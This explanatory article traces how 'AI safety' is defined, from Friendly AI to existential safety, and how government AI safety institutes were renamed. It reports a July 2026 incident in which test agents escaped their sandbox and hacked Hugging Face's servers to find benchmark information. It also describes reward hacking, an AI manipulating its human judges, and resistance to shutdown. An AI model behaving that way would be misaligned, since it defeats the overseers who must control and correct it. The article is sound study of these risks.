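# What "AI safety" means: defining the field by smarter-than-human AI and its outcomes

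## What the definition says

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy that deals with harm from AI systems. People in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that make models behave as their developers intend, draft rules for companies and governments, and forecast how fast AI will advance. They disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any harm from any AI system, including a biased credit-scoring program. Others reserve it for machines more capable than people and the possibility that such machines end human civilisation.

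One of the narrower definitions describes AI safety as interdisciplinary work to ensure that smarter-than-human AI produces excellent rather than disastrous outcomes. "Smarter-than-human AI" here means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. Many writers call it superintelligence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, used similar wording in the title of a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The team behind AISafety.info, an introductory website, says at the end of *What is AI safety?* that it aims to make the effects of future AI "beneficial rather than catastrophic".

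The definition has four parts: a kind of work, an object, a goal, and something to avoid.

### The work, the goal and the disaster

"Interdisciplinary" means that the work draws on several academic fields. Computer scientists train and test the models, moral philosophers study what makes an outcome excellent, and economists, legal scholars and political scientists study how to get rival companies and states to take precautions. AISafety.info divides the work along similar lines. Alignment research is technical and conceptual work on getting AI systems to do what people want. Policy and governance means setting up institutions that get companies and governments to adopt good safety practices. Strategy and forecasting means building models of how AI will develop and which actions would make it go better. An older version of *What is AI safety?* counted supporting efforts, such as outreach and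 education, as AI safety work. The current version says only that people sometimes include them, which leaves open whether someone who runs a training course works in AI safety.

The word "work" also marks this as a definition of a field. Other authors use "AI safety" for a property of a machine. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, likewise calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. The two senses are compatible, but mixing them up causes much confusion. For example, a company may show that its chatbot has the property of being safe without having contributed anything to the field.

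The goal in this definition is unusual because it includes excellent outcomes as well as the avoidance of disaster, so "the two-sided definition" is a convenient name for it. Safety normally means the absence of accidents, and by that standard an airline that cancels all its flights has a perfect safety record. Under the two-sided definition, the field would have missed its goal if smarter-than-human AI arrived, hurt nobody and brought nothing of value. The wording leaves it unclear whether a world that never builds such AI would also have missed the goal.

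People don't agree on what "excellent" means. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work, has the same problem with the milder word "good". It defines the research topic as how to build highly capable AI that has "good outcomes" once it is switched on, and warns that both "good" and "advanced agent", its term for such a system, are placeholders for ideas that people still dispute.

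"Disastrous" has no fixed scale either. Writers who single out smarter-than-human AI usually have existential risk in mind, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. That loss could happen even if people survive, for instance under a dictatorship that AI keeps in power permanently. A war that killed a third of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe in this sense. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, use the term "AI existential safety" for preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. These can include catastrophes that don't kill everyone. The three writers think such risks are more likely to come from future systems that are more capable and general than those available when they wrote.

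### Other published definitions

AISafety.info defines AI safety broadly as "preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm", but the site focuses on the existential risk that powerful future systems could pose. A footnote explains this focus by saying that people mostly use the term in the context of existential risk, though some also apply it to reducing harm from current systems. People who want to be exact say "AI existential safety" or "AGI safety". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Bengio and colleagues define as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The site's definition covers many more systems than the two-sided definition and sets a lower bar for them. The team mentions benefit in its mission statement but not in its definition.

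A companion page, AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, defines this narrower focus by three conditions. The danger must be on the scale of human extinction, come from future systems that can outsmart humans, and result from AI acting in ways its designers and users did not intend, rather than from AI following human instructions to do harm.

That last condition excludes misuse, in which a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system that does what it is told. Current examples include AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks. The two-sided definition does not exclude misuse. Suppose a terrorist group used a smarter-than-human system to design a pandemic, and the system obeyed every instruction. Smarter-than-human AI would have produced a disastrous outcome, so preventing it falls within the field under the two-sided definition, but outside the website's focus. Other authors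 draw the line differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* ties safety to "non-adversarial environments", where nobody attacks or abuses the system, while Bengio and colleagues count both malicious misuse and malfunction as safety failures.

Alignment needs to be distinguished from AI safety, partly because people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as AISafety.info notes. In its most common sense, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* adds that the system should keep trying to do what people want even if circumstances change fundamentally, for example if it becomes smarter than humans and gains great influence over society. Bengio and colleagues let context determine whose intentions and values count, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This matters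 for the two-sided definition because a system aligned with the terrorist group in the example above is aligned in the common sense and produces a disaster. Arbital avoids this problem by including good outcomes in the meaning of alignment, but that makes alignment as hard to define as goodness.

The usual encyclopedia definition also calls AI safety an interdisciplinary field, but one that prevents accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems in general. It adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks from advanced models, so smarter-than-human AI is an emphasis rather than a defining feature. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, omits that emphasis and defines the field as one "concerned with preventing harmful consequences resulting from the use of artificial intelligence systems". Neither definition includes a threshold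 of capability or a positive goal.

Governments tend to prefer engineering terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) gives its aim in the subtitle as a "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". Its topics include evaluating systems, methods for verifying that a system works as specified, and assessing loss-of-control risk. This is a positive goal of a sort, but a modest one, because people can trust and rely on a machine that hasn't made the world excellent.

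The wide definitions overlap with AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and related social effects of AI, mostly in systems already in use. For example, fixing a hiring program that marks down women's applications is AI safety work under the AI Now wording, but not under the two-sided definition, because the program is nowhere near smarter than a human. Practice has mostly followed the narrower definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field have historically treated bias, misinformation and privacy as more marginal topics. The *International AI Safety Report* has also narrowed. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues limited the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and presented the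 report as a complement to other assessments of the broader concerns, such as that of a United Nations scientific panel.

### What "smarter than human" means

In 1965, before most of the field's vocabulary existed, the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces this definition, which people still quote. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could build a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last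 invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) already outlines both sides of the definition, the great benefit and the worry about control. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's strict standard requires a machine to far surpass any person in *all* intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed it a little in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes his definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" excludes a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. It also allows for the occasional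 domain where superiority is impossible. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who plays perfectly.

Bostrom also distinguished three ways to exceed human intelligence. A machine might think as a person does, only far faster. Many lesser intellects might work together so well that the group outperforms any existing human organisation. Or a single mind might be better in quality, as human minds are better than those of other animals. The two-sided definition allows any of these. It excludes the weakest form of AGI, because a system that only equalled a competent person at everything would be AGI by Bengio and colleagues' definition but would not be smarter than human.

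Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote, "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answers him in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that *Book Review* (2020) reprints. Russell says a machine could exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter than a human even by Kelly's standard. But he does not think the reply needs so strong an assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees, although people plainly have more power. Russell's reply supports a comparison of overall power but supplies no unit for measuring it, and Kelly is right that there is no single scale on which "human" is a point.

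### Why these systems get a definition of their own

Most technologies become safe as people use them, see how they fail and fix them. Those who single out smarter-than-human AI think this process could fail at several steps.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and the scores often come from human judges. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a system that writes stories for a human to grade. Strictly speaking, the system's objective is to write a story that the human will score highly. This matches the goal of writing a good story only as long as the human understands what the system is doing well enough to score it correctly. A system much smarter than the judge might find it easier to manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a bad story a high score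 than to write a good one. The same problem arises with computer code or a scientific proof that no reviewer can follow.

Inspecting an AI system's internals instead of its output is currently hard. AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* describes companies as "growing" AI rather than building it. A training process adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows how the resulting system works.

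A smarter-than-human system may also be hard to correct. When ordinary software misbehaves, somebody patches it or turns it off. Soares argued that a machine only ever executes its code, so there is no use imagining that it will break free of it. He thought the serious question was how to make sure that the objectives people specify are correct, and how to limit the damage when they are not. If the objectives are wrong and the system is more capable than its operators, it may be able to stop them from fixing it. Many researchers expect that it would try to, since a machine that has been switched off cannot achieve its goal. Others, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, see no reason for a machine to want to preserve itself.

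Aviation became safe in part because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aeroplane. No one could make such corrections after an AI failure that killed everyone or put people permanently out of power. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. How much the inability to recover matters depends on how quickly AI improves. If machines took fifty years to pass from the level of an average person to well beyond the best, people would have decades to work alongside them, test them and build institutions around them. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described might leave very little time for this.

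### Where systems stood in 2026

The definition does not specify when a system becomes smarter than human, and the uneven abilities of 2026 systems make that point hard to identify. In February 2026, a report by Bengio and colleagues described the abilities of leading AI as "jagged". Several systems had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, at gold-medal level. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, highlights the same report's finding that agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Yet leading systems still had trouble counting the objects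 in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors during long tasks.

Figures like these go out of date within months, and the weak spots seen in February may have changed by autumn. The difficulty of combining them into an overall comparison will last longer. Roughly one Olympiad contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so winning one puts a machine level with very gifted teenagers but is little evidence of how it compares with the best professional mathematicians. A top 5% result also leaves open how a machine compares with the very best. It helps to distinguish machines that perform about as well as most people, machines that beat everybody most of the time, and machines that beat everybody by a wide margin. A single system can be at a different level in each subject, so whether it is "smarter than human" depends on which subjects count and how many exceptions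 "nearly all" allows.

An episode from July 2026 falls in the blurred region. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used security flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and were looking for information about the benchmark they were being tested on. This took expert skill in one line of work, but it does not make the agents better than the best humans at nearly everything. On a strict reading, the episode therefore lies outside the two-sided definition, even though the agents had escaped the controls OpenAI had set for them.

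Writers on loss of control differ in how strictly they read the threshold. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a review of the definitions in use, found some that refer explicitly to superintelligence, while Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The talk *1hr talk intro to agi safety* also takes the looser view. It reserves "superintelligent" for systems much better than humans at essentially all important cognitive tasks, but says that a system well short of that, competent in only some domains, could be extremely dangerous.

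On the strict reading, AI safety is about AI that does not exist yet, and people disagree about how far off it is. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from MIRI, says the leading AI companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

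## How the field came to be called AI safety

People concerned about smarter-than-human AI had an organisation and a vocabulary years before "AI safety" came into common use. Since 2001 they have used at least half a dozen names for their subject. They chose some to sound less like science fiction, and others because the previous name had come to cover too much.

### Friendly AI and safety engineering

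Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, coined the term "Friendly AI". In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its original mission was to build advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. According to Burden and colleagues, Yudkowsky expected that, by default, an AI that could modify itself would improve so quickly that it would soon have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He thought this power was unavoidable, but whether the AI would use it, and for what, remained open.

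Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that is generally benevolent and whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. In his design, the AI's main goal was to become friendlier. It would start with a rough notion of friendliness rather than a finished moral code, and correct that notion from experience using Bayesian methods, which adjust beliefs to new evidence.

Friendly AI covered much of the same ground as the two-sided definition. It concerned machines far more capable than people, and it required them to help people as well as not harm them. It had little to do with misuse, or with competition between the companies and governments that might build such machines.

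The word "Friendly" was easy to misunderstand. It was a technical term for an AI that is safe and useful, but most people hear a description of manners, and the capital letter that marks the technical sense is lost in speech. "Singularity", the supposed point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend, was worse. The British astronomer Martin Rees, whom Burden and colleagues quote, placed its best-known proponents at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture. Yudkowsky's institute gradually gave up trying to build advanced AI and turned to the dangers of building it. It also dropped "Singularity" from its name, a change Burden and colleagues date to 2012.

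By then Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already proposed the term "AI safety engineering" in a 2011 conference paper. He considered machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions, misguided. He wanted a branch of engineering instead, and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove they were safe even while rewriting themselves. His term described what a machine's builders should be able to demonstrate, while Yudkowsky's described the goals the machine should have. Yampolskiy's term also drew on the standing of engineering, a profession that already certified bridges and reactors.

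### The open letter and the concrete problems

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, many of them AI researchers. The letter's title used the phrase "robust and beneficial" to describe AI, rather than "safe" or "friendly". The letter called for research on making increasingly capable systems do what people want and on maximising their benefit to society.

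Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote a longer document on research priorities to accompany it. They divided the technical work into four areas: verification (whether the builders built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (whether outsiders can tamper with it) and control (whether people can still fix a system that was built wrong). They applied these questions to near-term software as well as to a possible intelligence explosion. They also discussed unemployment, autonomous weapons and legal liability. On liability, they noted that carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits even if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States.

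"Robust and beneficial" is an accurate label for all this but an awkward name for a field. The following year Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and listed five research problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

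- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot should not knock over a vase because the quickest route goes through it.
- Avoiding reward hacking. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might cover the mess up, or stop looking.
- Scalable oversight. The robot has to treat a lost phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although its owner can't answer a question about every object on the floor.
- Safe exploration. It may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
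- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

None of these problems requires a machine smarter than any human, but all of them get worse with one. A superintelligent system that optimises for the wrong thing and ignores side effects is the disaster Yudkowsky had been writing about for fifteen years, and the cleaning robot has the same fault on a scale small enough to study.

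### Was the name a bid for respectability?

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a 2026 blog post, gives an insider's account of why the word "safety" caught on. Its author has long belonged to the community that fears human extinction from AI, wrote a PhD thesis in 2021, and was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety body. These details fit David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

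The author thinks the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern legitimate, by broadening it to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The post cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. The strategy partly worked, but it brought in people who did not share the original worry. Yarin Gal, the British body's other research director when the author joined, called his field AI safety but did not apply the label "AI existential safety" to himself. The author says people had popularised that label specifically to fight this dilution, which had seemed useful a few years earlier.

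Documents from the time support part of this account. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) says that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. At least one co-author, Paul Christiano, had already written about how to control systems far more capable than people, so leaving them out was a choice. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) says that most work relevant to human survival is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of the smaller ones. It adds that the association with science fiction deterred some academics from the subject.

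The dates fit the post's account less well. Yampolskiy was using "safety" in 2011, and the 2015 letter mostly used other words. Of the five earlier research agendas that Critch and Krueger list, published between 2014 and 2018, only *Concrete Problems* has "safety" in its title, while three others have some form of "align". The subject therefore widened around 2015, but "safety" became its usual label somewhat later than the post suggests.

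The motive is harder to establish. Researchers may have written about cleaning robots to gain respectability, or because they wanted to run experiments and nobody could run one on a superintelligence. Critch and Krueger say that researchers choose everyday applications "for the sake of concreteness", and they call the overlap with present-day problems "a feature, not a bug". They also cite a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, in which 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and only 12% wanted less. Safety researchers' colleagues were apparently less hostile than the respectability explanation implies, though many may have been thinking of lost jobs or faulty software rather than extinction.

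Some people probably had one motive, some had the other, and some had both. If Krueger did write the post, it isn't independent confirmation of what he and Critch wrote in 2020.

### Existential safety

People used to distinguish ordinary accidents from extinction by speaking of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. The 2026 post raises two objections to these labels. They implied that existential risk was far off, and people grouped AI ethics with work on crash-proof cars under "short-term", although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other.

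"Existential safety" is defined by what is at stake instead of by date. Critch and Krueger focus on human extinction, not on all global catastrophes, because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. In 2020 they thought that existing systems were too limited in ability and scope to pose such a risk, but they did not conclude that research on those systems was irrelevant. A technique that makes self-driving cars safe might carry over to much more powerful AI, or it might fail to carry over and give people a false sense of security. Finding out which techniques generalise is therefore a research problem in its own right.

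Critch and Krueger treated AI ethics similarly. People seldom call an unfair or unaccountable program a safety problem, because it often doesn't threaten anyone's body or property. But if AI came to have much more influence over the world, who governs it and how fairly could become a matter of survival, much as badly governed human institutions already endanger the public. So although the term separates extinction from lesser harms, their use of it did not exclude the people who study those harms.

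It also covers different systems from the two-sided definition. Critch and Krueger argue that AI could cause extinction without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as a human. They therefore use a threshold based on impact instead of intelligence, which they call "prepotence". An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. A swarm of fairly unintelligent machines might qualify if they copied themselves and could not be recalled.

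Critch and Krueger's 29 research directions cover cases with one or many people and one or many AI systems, because a system can serve its owner perfectly and still contribute to a disaster. For example, two rival companies could each order an obedient AI to win by any means, and disaster could follow without either system malfunctioning. They count unsafe development races among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe, along with economic displacement and "human enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines for skills they once had. They also include a breakdown in people's ability to discuss the subject.

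Critch and Krueger aim for survival, a narrower goal than that of Friendly AI. Survival is necessary for an excellent outcome but falls far short of one. They begin with what AI could do for poverty, medicine and clean energy, but then write almost entirely about risk because, they say, researchers already talk about the benefits of their work.

Yudkowsky did the same more bluntly in the early 2020s, when he began to write of "AI notkilleveryoneism". He complained that other people had taken over "AI safety", and then "AI alignment", for such work as keeping chatbots from saying offensive things. The new word is ugly and spells out its meaning, which makes it difficult to take over. But it is also difficult to use in a grant application or the name of a ministry, and it has remained mostly online slang. Taken literally, it also implies that a world in which AI kept everyone alive but miserable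 would be a success.

### How alignment and safety traded places

"Alignment" was at first a specialists' term. MIRI used it in the title of a 2014 research agenda on aligning superintelligence with human interests, and Arbital's entry on alignment gives "Friendly AI" as another name for the same problem. According to the 2026 post, people used "AI alignment" specifically for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone in pursuit of the wrong goals. "Safety" was the broader, more harmless term. As late as 2021, a PhD thesis by the post's author described "AI alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "AI safety", and said it had become the more popular term.

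Alignment then became a routine part of building language models. In 2022 OpenAI published a method for "aligning" its models to follow instructions. People ranked the models' answers, and training favoured the kinds of answer they preferred. The method made the product better, and soon every large AI company needed staff who could use it. Engineers could now work on alignment without thinking about extinction, as they could once work on safety.

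The word "safety" moved in the other direction. Public warnings about extinction in 2023 used it, and so did the governments that responded to them. According to the post, "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. A researcher recently told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

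This is one conversation, and the reversal isn't complete. Many people still use "alignment" for the superintelligence problem, and "safety" also describes the filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb. But a plausible explanation for the anecdote is that the respectable word is whichever one has more ordinary, paid work attached to it at the time, and that once the word comes to mean mostly that work, people who care about extinction look for another.

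### Governments adopt the word

In November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general models. The text agreed by the participating countries, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is vaguer. It calls for AI that is safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and welcomes work on inclusive growth and human rights. A definition this broad is useful in diplomacy because the United States and China could both sign it.

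Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute. This was the body's third name within a year, after Foundation Model Taskforce and Frontier AI Taskforce, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. In the foreword, the minister, Michelle Donelan, quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. She also promised to move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical, so the government shared the worry about respectability.

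The paper set out four areas for early testing. "Dual-use capabilities" meant abilities that could help people commit cybercrime or make a biological or chemical weapon. "Societal impacts" included privacy harms, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. "System safety and security" concerned whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. "Loss of control" covered a model's ability to deceive human operators, copy itself and adapt to attempts to intervene. The institute therefore took on existential safety, misuse and a good part of AI ethics under one heading. The government said that both safety and security were in scope, and that the institute would not declare any particular system "safe".

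The United States created its own AI Safety Institute at the same time, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In May 2024 the US Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, published the institute's strategy. The strategy rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science.

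### From safety to security

Safety usually concerns harm that nobody intends, while security concerns harm that somebody does intend. For example, a medical program is unsafe if it recommends the wrong dose and insecure if it lets a hacker change the dose. In politics, "AI security" has more to do with protecting a country from people who use AI to attack it than with protecting AI systems from attackers.

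The distinction works poorly once the AI system itself behaves like an intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without any person ordering it, which was a security breach for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said its work "won't change".

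Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament from the same day, said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including bias and discrimination, as one of four testing priorities. It may be a fair description of how the staff spent their time, since the paper only listed what early tests would "likely" cover. Still, bias was dropped from the official remit, while loss of control remained. The press release does not mention loss of control by name, but in both documents of 24 February Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models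 themselves" as well as from malicious people, and said that the government could not ignore them. The new remit was arguably closer than the old one to the concerns of someone worried mainly about smarter-than-human AI, even though the institute's name no longer included the word "safety".

The American change was more substantial. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025) turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick justified the change by saying that national security had for too long been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations", which would no longer limit innovators. He still required commercial systems to meet national security standards, so he was presumably objecting to what earlier officials had counted as national security.

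CAISI's list of duties does not contain the word "safety". The centre develops voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with companies to test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It assesses American and foreign systems, and looks for possible hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. It also defends American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for American dominance of international standards. The list does not include loss of control, and the focus on "demonstrable" risks would seem to count against any danger that only a future system could pose.

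Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an American advocacy group, described the change as the same core mission under a new name. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued, so MacKenzie's reading holds for much of the technical work. But Carvao is right about the rest of the mandate, because helping American companies resist foreign regulation is a different job from making AI safe.

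The 2026 post attributes some of the rebranding as "AI security" to politics. It says that the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness", which made it easier to dismiss fears of unemployment, killer robots and extinction along with complaints about biased chatbots. The British case partly fits this explanation, since Kyle distanced the institute from disputes about bias and speech but kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. Lutnick's complaint about censorship is also consistent with it, although the American institute's new name contained neither "safety" nor "security". If this explanation is right, "AI safety" had become a political liability by 2025 because of the same broadening that made the term respectable around 2015.

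Other governments were less consistent. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. A month later, the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The French body, founded two weeks before the British renaming, uses the word *sécurité* in its name, which can mean either safety or security.

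In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that the new term invites confusion with the established meaning of superintelligence.

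The order uses the words more broadly. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition currently includes credit-scoring programs. The president's science adviser is to propose a new legal definition, which may be narrower.

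## Why the danger is described as indifference

The main argument for fearing smarter-than-human AI has changed very little through all these changes of name. Its proponents expect machines to pursue goals in which human welfare doesn't count, and to kill or dispossess people in the process, out of indifference rather than hatred.

Indifference here means having goals that give human welfare no weight, so that people come to harm as a side effect. Malice means wanting to harm others for its own sake. Suppose an AI system controls a dam above a village. A malicious system would open the gates to drown the villagers. An indifferent one would open them because it needed the water further down the valley and its goals gave no weight to the villagers' lives. An incompetent one would try to protect the village but misjudge the rain. Negligence is the failure to take precautions owed to others.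 The company that owns the dam would be negligent if, for example, it skipped safety tests to start operating it before winter.

A negligent company may install an indifferent machine, and then both descriptions apply. Distinguishing indifference from incompetence takes more care, because greater intelligence corrects incompetence but makes indifference more dangerous. A more intelligent system would forecast the rain correctly, but if it were indifferent, it would also find uses for more water and better ways to get it.

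Writers on AI use "indifferent" in the sense that a lawnmower is indifferent to frogs, meaning that nothing in its design responds to them. The word doesn't refer to a mood, as it might for a person who could care but doesn't.

### Three early versions

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He wrote that whoever starts a machine that acts too quickly for people to intervene had better be sure that the purpose put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it.

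In the most quoted version, from a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The physicist Stephen Hawking said in a 2015 Q&A on Reddit that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He pointed out that someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam needn't have anything against ants.

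These failures differ slightly. Wiener's machine does what people asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. The other two versions also fit a machine whose goals nobody chose. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls picking the right goal "outer alignment" and getting any particular goal into a system "inner alignment", and it considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty. On this view, developers can't yet cause the failure Wiener described, because they have no reliable way to give a system the goal they choose.

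### The argument in steps

Later writers turned these remarks into an argument with premises. MIRI's essay and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a page from a group that studies how AI might develop, arrange it differently, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Current training methods do not reliably produce a system that cares about people.
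3. Agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. This is instrumental convergence.
4. A smarter-than-human system could take the resources that people live on, even if they resisted.
5. Therefore people would lose what they need to survive, although nothing hated them.

*The Problem* illustrates this indifference with Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, and it never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or pity. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue its goals in the physical world in the same way. It compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without a thought.

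The essay describes three ways an indifferent superintelligence could cause human extinction. It might use up the air, water, food and sunlight that people depend on. It might remove people because they could build a second superintelligence with other goals. Or it might expand its factories so fast that their waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable within months.

In 2023, Soares was answering the question of why such a system wouldn't leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids instead. He replied that it could do both. By his rough recollection, burning the living things on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. And if the system collected the Sun's light for itself, the Earth would freeze even if the system had no use for anything on it.

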